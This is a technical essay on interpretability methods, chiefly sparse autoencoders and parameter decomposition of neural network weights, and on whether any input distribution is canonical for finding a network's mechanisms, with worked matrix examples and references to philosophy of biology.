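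3. The activations at one layer may also fail to show which of their directions later layers read.
4. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation has no other information about what the network uses.
5. Such a method will therefore probably return features of the activations that aren't features of the model.

Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes each number separately. The curve is still present in the activations, and an analyst might think it meaningful. Or suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only the combination of them that does so. An analyst can distinguish that direction from the other nine using the next layer's weights, but not from the activations alone.

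In the comments under the essay, readers objected that an analyst can test a latent by changing it and watching the output. One of the essay's authors replied that a direction merely close to a real feature would also pass this test. Another reader thought it hardly matters whether a method finds "red" and "square" or "red square", as long as people can understand the result. The reply was that individual neurons also contain all the right information, divided differently, and that the whole task is to find the network's own division. That answer works well if the aim is to reverse engineer the network, but less well if an analyst only wants to know whether a concept is present. The essay also argues only that its conclusion is likely, and its authors grant that this is "not a knockdown argument".

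### Latents that change with the text

Training an autoencoder on different text changes its latents, even when the model stays the same. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the "refusal direction" in the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had linked this direction to a chat model's refusal of requests. An autoencoder trained on the Pile couldn't rebuild the direction from a few interpretable latents. One trained on chat data did better, and its latents also worked better for steering the model's refusals.

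In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with GemmaScope, a set of autoencoders trained on broad data, at the same layer of two Gemma 2 models. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations. The published medical examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis and for femur fractures, while the GemmaScope examples include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The contrast isn't perfect, since one medical latent responds to "lapse", as in "prolapse".

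Both results are consistent with the latents describing the model accurately. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training on broad text uses them for common patterns. Different text may select different features that the model has, much as calibration text in pruning changes which existing weights are kept. The refusal result supports this reading, because the autoencoder trained on the Pile had missed something that matters to the model's behaviour.

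*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) bears more directly on the worry that components describe the data rather than the network. The metrics measure how well a written explanation of an autoencoder latent matches the inputs that activate it. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any interpretable latents found in it must come from the text and the architecture. But different latents can get the same scores, so the finding is a stronger objection to the metrics than to the autoencoders.

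### Latents that change with the dictionary size

The choice of $M$ also matters, because a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents in place of one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In one case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same text and the same layer of GPT-2 Small. To compare two autoencoders, they inserted latents from the larger one into the smaller one. Some insertions reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder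 had been missing that information. For example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" appeared in the autoencoder with 1,536 latents but had no counterpart in the one with 768. Other insertions increased the error because they duplicated latents already there.

Larger dictionaries also combined existing latents. Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with E, among others. These parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the larger dictionary's latents are more than sums of simpler ones. Even so, many of them could be broken down further, and the small autoencoders were incomplete.

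Random starting values can also change which features a run finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, even though nothing else differed between them. Some of the differences above may therefore come from the starting values rather than the text.

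### Why weights limit splitting

Braun and colleagues answer the problem of feature splitting with a thought experiment about a layer that applies a single $d$-dimensional linear map to language data. A transcoder can keep adding narrower latents, each for a smaller group of inputs, and its description becomes sparser every time. They argue that APD would return one $d$-dimensional component. Adding more components wouldn't lower its losses, because the components would no longer sum to the original weights.

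A small case shows what stops the splitting. Let the layer be the two-dimensional identity matrix, and take eight unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_8$ in the plane, spaced 22.5° apart. A transcoder could use one latent for each direction, with only one active at a time. The matching rank-one pieces are $u_iu_i^\top$, and each returns the correct output on its own direction. But they add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_iu_i^\top=4I,$$

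so with all the pieces in place the output is four times too large. If we shrink every piece to a quarter of its size, the sum is right, but an input along any of the eight directions now needs seven pieces. Dividing the matrix into its two coordinates never requires more than two.

The limit holds in any number of dimensions. A rank-one piece that alone maps the direction $u_i$ to itself must have the form $u_ir_i^\top$ with $r_i^\top u_i=1$, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 1. The $d$-dimensional identity has trace $d$, so a sum of such pieces can equal it only if there are exactly $d$ of them, however many kinds of input the data contain. This fits the earlier toy experiment, in which SPD split a two-dimensional identity matrix into two pieces even though five features passed through it.

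The sum isn't enough by itself, though, because a leftover component, here $-3I$, could make the total correct again, as in the earlier lookup table of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say the key reason VPD avoids feature splitting is that unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination.

They also tested the claim on their four-layer language model by giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run (about 19,000 to 156,000). The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

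A second test measured how many items in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. When a transcoder with about 4,000 latents was compared with one of about 32,000, 57.0% of the smaller transcoder's latents did. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7% of subcomponents did. But this test favors VPD, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between writing directions, and even repeated VPD runs of the same size averaged only 0.48. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting.

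That number is also weak evidence of whether VPD finds the same subcomponents each time. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs with different random starts. Those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, averaged 0.44. VPD may therefore resist splitting without being more reproducible than the methods that split.

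### "Cat OR car"

By the same reasoning, Braun and colleagues suggest defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. Under this definition, "cat OR car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to it. If any function of the input counted as a feature, "cat OR car" would be as good a feature as "cat".

This works only if the decomposition finds the right mechanisms, and an example from Chughtai and Bushnaq can be adapted to test that. They imagine a network whose activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape independently. A sparse autoencoder with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would require two.

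Parameter decomposition can go wrong here as well. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The next matrix is the identity, so it passes colour to one output and shape to another. The natural division has one piece for each coordinate, and every object needs both. Another division is the mixed pair from the earlier identity-matrix example:

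$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand piece gives the whole output on blue squares and red circles and zero on red squares and blue circles, while the right-hand piece does the reverse. Each object therefore needs only one piece, and an analyst can remove the other wholly or partly without changing the output. VPD's penalties on importance and frequency would both favour this division, even though the weights were supposed to rule out components such as "blue square or red circle".

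The weights do help if the network represents the objects differently. Suppose it uses a separate coordinate for each of blue, red, square and circle. The vectors for a blue square and a red circle then have the same sum as those for a red square and a blue circle. A reading direction that gives zero on any three of these objects must also give zero on the fourth, so no set of rank-one pieces can handle the objects one at a time. A sparse autoencoder could still give each object its own latent.

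More varied inputs can also restore the natural division. As in the earlier example, the coordinate pieces become the better choice once more than half of the inputs use only one coordinate, here a colour without a shape or a shape without a colour.

### Rank-one pieces of a larger map

The linear-map thought experiment also assumes that the whole map can be returned as one component, which APD allows but its successors with rank-one components do not. Even for APD, a single component is the shortest description only when inputs usually require most of the map at once.

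SPD and VPD must build the map from at least $d$ rank-one pieces, and either the random initialization or the data can determine which ones. In a targeted decomposition, the pieces may cover only part of the map. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered a slice of the identity matrix from a single feature.

Grouping the pieces afterwards raised the average similarity of the best matches between VPD runs only from 0.28 to 0.32, though a better-tuned procedure might do more. Grouping should restore the larger map, since the pieces have the same sum however the method divided it. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it comes too late to affect the ablation tests. During training, VPD removes two pieces of a rank-two mechanism by different amounts, whereas a true rank-two component would have both removed by the same amount. This stricter test may force the method to treat more pieces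 as necessary.

Requiring the pieces to sum to the weights, and to be removable in any combination, prevents a method from adding a new piece for every regularity in the text. But many divisions of the weights meet these requirements, and the input data determines which one the method returns. The data can favour combinations such as "blue square or red circle", or lead the method to merge mechanisms that always occur together. If two decompositions of the same matrix, made using different text, both meet the requirements, an analyst can be confident that both divide the same weights, but not that either division matches the one in the network's computation.

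## Whether any input distribution is canonical

An analyst could choose between two such decompositions by showing that one set of inputs is the right one to use. Calling a distribution canonical can mean that the network itself determines which distribution should be used to decompose it, that the distribution determines a single decomposition, or that the choice hardly matters because the components are the same on every reasonable distribution.

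An input distribution doesn't always determine a unique decomposition, even in toy networks. For a fixed distribution, the identity matrix inside the five-feature network can be split into two rank-one matrices in infinitely many equally good ways. The components can also change with the distribution. For example, the best split of the five-feature matrix changes from columns to rows as the features become more common.

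A network's weights also cannot single out a distribution by themselves. Suppose a linear network $\hat x=Wx$ is trained to copy its input until the error is zero. $W$ ends up as the identity matrix whether the training inputs are $(1,0)^\top$ and $(0,1)^\top$ or $(1,1)^\top$ and $(1,-1)^\top$. The two networks behave alike on every possible input, but the decomposition that requires only one piece per training input differs between them. For the first network, it is the split by coordinate. For the second, that split requires two pieces per input, while the mixed pair from the earlier examples, whose pieces read from $(1,1)^\top$ and $(1,-1)^\top$, requires only one.

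If anything about a network singles out one input distribution, it has to come from outside the weights, and the obvious candidate is the network's history.

### The case for the training distribution

The argument for using the training distribution has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradients computed on the training inputs shaped the weights.
2. A mechanism is something that training built.
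3. An analyst should therefore measure importance on the inputs that did the building.

Braun and colleagues write that gradient descent "etches" mechanisms into a network's weights, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* repeats the idea. Both use it to argue that analysts should look for mechanisms in the weights. A conclusion about which inputs to use also requires the second premise.

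The first premise has good mathematical support. If a matrix $W$ receives the activation $x$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output $Wx$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,x^\top$. After many steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the weights are

$$W_{\text{final}}=W_{\text{initial}}-\eta\sum_s g_s\,x_s^\top.$$

Every change that training makes is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads from an activation that occurred during training. Plain gradient descent therefore can't add anything that reads only from a direction missing from those activations.

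The same formula leads to an objection, because the initial weights survive in the missing directions. Take a network that starts from random weights and learns to map $(1,0)^\top$ to $(2,0)^\top$, with no other training inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3\\-0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0.3\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trained network returns $(0.3,0.4)^\top$ on the input $(0,1)^\top$, an output left over from its random initialization. The components must add up to all the network's weights, so they have to include this leftover.

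An analyst could reply by decomposing only the change that training made. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training of a trained model). But a network may also rely on weights that training never changed. If the left column had started at $(2,0)^\top$, the gradient would have been zero from the beginning, and the network would still use that column on every training input. The second premise is safer if a mechanism is defined as something that training built or kept.

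Even this version makes a mechanism depend on the past. The philosopher Garson defends such a view for biology in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*. Garson accepts that if a molecule-for-molecule copy of you came into existence by chance, its heart would pump blood, but argues that it would have no mechanism for pumping, because it lacks the right history. Likewise, a defender of the training distribution has to say that the two copying networks with identical weights contain different mechanisms, although no experiment on the networks could tell them apart.

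Research on parameter decomposition seems to assume that a network can have correct components even if training didn't produce them. Braun and colleagues hand-wrote the weights of their network with four gated functions, and they treat its four groups of neurons as the correct division. Someone who considers the training distribution canonical could appeal to the designer's intentions instead of training, but then the inputs would matter because of what the designer had in mind, not because of gradients.

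How often an input occurs in the training data helps determine, in one sense, where the weights end up. If the weights have settled by the end of training, the gradients cancel on average, and that average counts each input as often as it occurs in the data. This is the best reply to the argument for weighting inputs by their gradients instead of counting them. That argument starts from the fact that a training input affects the weights through its gradient, which shrinks as the network learns. For example, once a model gives "np" a probability of 0.999 after "import numpy as", further copies of that line change the weights very little.

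### Several stages, secret data and new uses

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. They first pretrain it on a large collection of text and often fine-tune it next on example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. "The training distribution" could mean the data from any of these stages or a mixture of them.

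The mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data affects which components are found. Suppose pretraining used the inputs $(1,0)^\top$ and $(0,1)^\top$, fine-tuning used $(1,1)^\top$, and the final matrix is again the identity. The average numbers of pieces needed are then as follows.

| How the analyst combines the stages | Coordinate pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| By number of inputs, with fine-tuning at 1% | 1.01 | 1.99 |
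| Each stage counts equally | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Only the last stage counts | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to choose a canonical distribution, because the model trains on text it generates, and that text changes as the model is updated. Text from earlier versions of the model shaped the final weights, so sampling from the finished model would not reproduce it.

An analyst could identify when each mechanism was learned by decomposing the pretrained model on its pretraining data, then decomposing each later change on the data that produced it. Bushnaq and colleagues also propose, as future work, expressing each training step in terms of existing subcomponents to see whether it strengthens, weakens or changes them, or creates new ones. This would avoid having to pick one mixture of data, but it might not explain the finished model, which runs with all the changes combined.

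The secrecy of training data is a weaker objection to treating the training distribution as canonical, because a distribution can be the right one even if only the developer knows it and can use it. Outsiders need a substitute, and they could estimate how much it changes the components by decomposing a model with public training data twice, once on the real data and once on an imitation, and comparing the results.

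The most serious objection to treating the training distribution as canonical is that people use models on inputs unlike any in training. A defender can reply that training determines the network's mechanisms and deployment affects only when the network uses them, which holds as long as new inputs use the same mechanisms as training inputs. It doesn't hold for the matrix with the leftover column, because if $(0,1)^\top$ turns up in deployment, the output comes entirely from weights that training never updated. An analyst investigating a harmful output would have to explain it whether or not training produced its cause. The training distribution is therefore better suited to explaining why a network has the weights it has than to explaining everything those weights can do.

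### Importance relative to a question

Another view is that the right distribution depends on the analyst's question. Bushnaq and colleagues lean this way when they ask for robustness only to the ablations an analyst is likely to perform, on the inputs the analyst cares about. They call a description that leaves out idle circuits "mostly mechanistically faithful" and accept it because it is much shorter and still predicts well in almost every case they care about. Here the analyst's purposes determine how much error is acceptable, but not necessarily what the components are.

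In Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method, the analyst's purpose also affects the components, because they advise choosing target data that fully capture the behaviour of interest. Unlike most circuit searches, the method does not require the analyst to name a task or a measure of success. It finds whatever matters on the chosen inputs, and the analyst works out the task from the components. Inputs alone therefore specify the behaviour of interest imprecisely. For example, the prompt "import numpy as" makes the model recall an abbreviation, but it also engages subcomponents that are active at the start of every line.

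Philosophers of science reached a similar position by studying biology. By a widely adopted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities are responsible for that phenomenon. Every mechanism is therefore a mechanism for some phenomenon. Philosophers sometimes call this Glennan's Law, although Stuart Kauffman stated it first. What belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the phenomenon, and different phenomena generally lead to different divisions of the same system. *Mechanisms, Counterfactuals and Laws* distinguishes "mechanisms-for" in this sense from "mechanisms-of", but finds that the recent literature always means mechanisms for certain behaviours.

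In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser distinguishes the parts of an object from the components of a mechanism. Biologists identify the parts of an object, such as a muscle fibre, by considering everything it characteristically does, but they identify the components of a mechanism by considering one behaviour, such as contraction. The mechanism for contraction leaves out many parts of the fibre and includes some things outside it, such as neurotransmitters. A full-data decomposition resembles the list of parts, and a targeted one resembles the mechanism for one behaviour, so the two could differ without either being wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the structure that stores calcium in a muscle fibre is the same whether it is counted as a part of the fibre or a component of the mechanism, whereas narrow inputs can merge two subcomponents into one that appears nowhere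 in the full-data decomposition.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism: the part must lie within the system, changing the part must change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon must change the part. Ablation tests only whether changing the part changes the phenomenon. To test the reverse, an analyst has to switch the behaviour on and off by changing the input, then check whether the component's activity changes. This requires inputs on which the behaviour is absent, so the target prompt alone isn't enough. The subcomponents specific to "numpy" would probably pass, while those active at the start of every line would probably fail and count as background conditions.

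### Are such mechanisms subjective?

If the analyst's question determines what the mechanisms are, then mechanisms may seem to exist only in the analyst's mind. The philosopher William Bechtel holds a similar view, arguing that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms on nature. Kaiser replies on behalf of realists that only the choice of phenomenon depends on our interests, and that once scientists have specified the phenomenon precisely enough, which parts are responsible for it is a fact about the world.

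The identity-matrix example supports this reply. How often $(1,1)^\top$ occurs determines the average number of pieces that each pair needs, regardless of who counts them or why the analyst chose those inputs.

But besides naming a behaviour, a precise specification must include the inputs and their frequencies, the outputs that count, the removals to test and the error the analyst will tolerate. Even a complete specification can leave a tie, as it does when $(1,1)^\top$ makes up half of the inputs, so under this reply mechanisms are objective but not necessarily unique.

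Judging components only by how well they fit the chosen inputs places no limit on the questions an analyst may ask. Somebody could decompose a model on texts whose length is a prime number and get components that are objectively the best for that set but useless for predicting anything else. To rule out such questions, an analyst needs a criterion other than fit to the chosen inputs.

### Reading the weights alone

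One could try to avoid choosing inputs by studying only the network's weights, which are the same whatever it reads, just as a program's source code is the same whatever data it receives. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson start from this hope of reading a network like a program, and measure how far the weights can mislead a reader who ignores the data.

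Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code. They then described it using "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one unit on another. Suppose that the token "IN" adds the vector $e$ to the model's activations, and that the score for "E" as the next token is the dot product of those activations with a vector $u$. The virtual weight from "IN" to "E" is then $u^\top e$. They calculated these weights between input tokens, text positions, output tokens and 4,096 features that a transcoder had learned from the model's MLP. The model has no normalisation steps, so the weights, about 331 million in total, are the same in every context.

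So many connections can't all be independent, because they pass through activation vectors with only 256 entries. If the model's directions were random and had length 1, two of them would typically overlap by about 0.06, but the largest of the 4,096 overlaps with one token would be a little over 0.2. These chance overlaps should make some virtual weights large, which is how interference weights arise.

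Turner and colleagues found a clear example in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

They scored each virtual weight $w$ in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions, measured as a KL divergence. For a weight that leads directly to an output token, it is

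$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source (1 if "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise), and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the output token. A large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose that "IN" is the current token 1% of the time. A weight of 4 to a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of $8\times10^{-8}$. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of $8\times10^{-4}$, which is 10,000 times as much.

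Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises when the weight is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\!\big(1-p(1-e^{-sw})\big)+s\,w\,\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 when the output token is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the logarithm is never above zero, so supporting a token that is never correct can only do harm. This is the case for "IN" and "utions".

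Both measures average over text, so a slight change in the text can change whether a weight counts as interference. With the same illustrative numbers, a weight of 4 and a probability of one in a million, the weight becomes helpful if the unlikely token follows "IN" more than about once in four million times. It would then no longer count as interference, even though the network is the same.

### What the measurements found

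Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. In one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most helpful, so reading the raw weights would have worked well. In another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. For "IN", sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and raised "E" to second place, behind "T".

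Weights can mislead in another way. One feature detects line breaks in code by combining signals from the surrounding code with strong negative weights from other whitespace. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so an analyst who read only the direct weights might think that it tracks position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and on real text the two contributions nearly cancel.

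Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, severely damaged the predictions. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, using a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average. By their estimate, an analyst could preserve 90% of the total helpfulness with 2.4% of the weights, but would need 13.6% to preserve 99%. They conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make even this tiny model readable, and suspect that a better set of units would help more.

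A defender of reading weights alone could answer that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is real, and Turner and colleagues agree that large virtual weights reflect a real part of what the model computes. A list of all 331 million virtual weights would be a complete description that favours no inputs, but it would be more than a hundred times as long as the original. To shorten it, an analyst needs a reason to leave some weights out, and the reasons that worked here came from data.

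Treating all inputs equally is also a choice of distribution. For a language model, it means drawing tokens uniformly at random, so the typical input is gibberish. Sparse Weight Decomposition without text makes a similar assumption about activations by weighting every direction equally.

A more promising idea is to compare decompositions one input at a time. If one decomposition never needs more pieces than another, and sometimes needs fewer, it is better no matter how often each input occurs. This test rules out the earlier lookup table, but it doesn't rank the columns and rows of the five-feature matrix. The columns need fewer pieces when one feature is active, and the rows need fewer when three or more are, so which is better overall depends on how often each case occurs.

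The interference study doesn't directly test parameter decomposition. A virtual weight is usually a product of several matrices, so removing that virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights. Turner and colleagues expect components found by APD and VPD to show similar interference when one component feeds into the next, but they didn't measure it. Their example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, though, because both "IN" and "utions" are ordinary tokens.

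### Which texts make a network look simple

The choice of text can also affect how easy a network seems to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post, responds to two posts from Goodfire, the company where several of VPD's developers work. Goodfire had argued that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one Goodfire experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

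The forum writer asks which prompts and documents these results came from. Interpretability is supposed to explain and predict problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, so an explanation should be tested on unfamiliar inputs. It should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. The post suggests five kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated decision problem;
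- gibberish;
- rare tokens and phrases that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise late in training;
- jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and other malicious prompts.

The title claims more than the post demonstrates, since the post reports no experiments. But arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose jailbreaks make up one token in 100,000, and a simplified model's loss on them is higher by 10, enough to ruin its predictions. The average loss would rise by only 0.0001, so a decomposition could fail completely on the texts that matter most for safety without visibly changing the average.

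### Stability across distributions

If no input distribution is canonical, an analyst could trust the components that keep appearing as the distribution changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glennan once proposed a similar standard for biology, under which a part should have properties that scientists can study outside the mechanism in which they found it. Critics replied that this excludes short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Kaiser also doubts that stability can identify the components of a mechanism, although many components are stable.

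The same difficulty arises in a network. A subcomponent used only for German can't reappear in a decomposition on CSS, however real it is. A fair test should therefore give all the distributions some text in common and compare only the components used on that text. It could work as follows:

1. Take a model with public training data, and choose a shared sample of, say, Python code.
2. Build several distributions by combining this sample with different material, such as web pages, scientific papers or conversations. With the targeted method, vary the non-target stream too, since a common one would push the results together.
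3. Decompose the model at least twice on each distribution, from different random starts.
4. Match the components that are important on the shared code, and measure how similar their weights are.
5. Subtract the similarity between runs on different distributions from the similarity between runs on the same one.

A gap near zero would mean changing the data made no more difference than changing the random start. That would be informative only if repeated runs agreed well, and full-data runs of VPD did not. The nested-prompt test on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" was a small step toward this comparison.

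Passing the test wouldn't prove that a component is correct. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, decomposition favours the same mixed pair of components for any collection of objects that each have one colour and one shape. One of these components stands for "blue square or red circle". The mixture would look stable however an analyst varied the frequencies of the objects.

The test would also reject a genuine mechanism, the identity matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues inserted into the five-feature network. Suppose features 4 and 5 lie at the two corners of the pentagon furthest from feature 2. One analyst decomposes the matrix on inputs in which either feature 2 or feature 4 is active, and another uses features 2 and 5. Each analyst's best decomposition has two pieces that add up exactly to the identity, with one piece active for each feature.

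The piece for feature 2 has the form $W_2r^\top$, where $W_2$ is the direction that represents the feature. The piece must give zero on the other feature in the data, so the reading direction $r$ has to be perpendicular to $W_4$ in one decomposition and to $W_5$ in the other. The two reading directions are 108° apart, which gives the two pieces a cosine similarity of −0.31. Both pieces give the same output on the shared inputs, but a test that compares their weights would count them as different. Adding up the pieces within each decomposition before comparing would remove the mismatch, since both sums are the identity. For a real network, however, the analyst would first have to know which pieces belong together.
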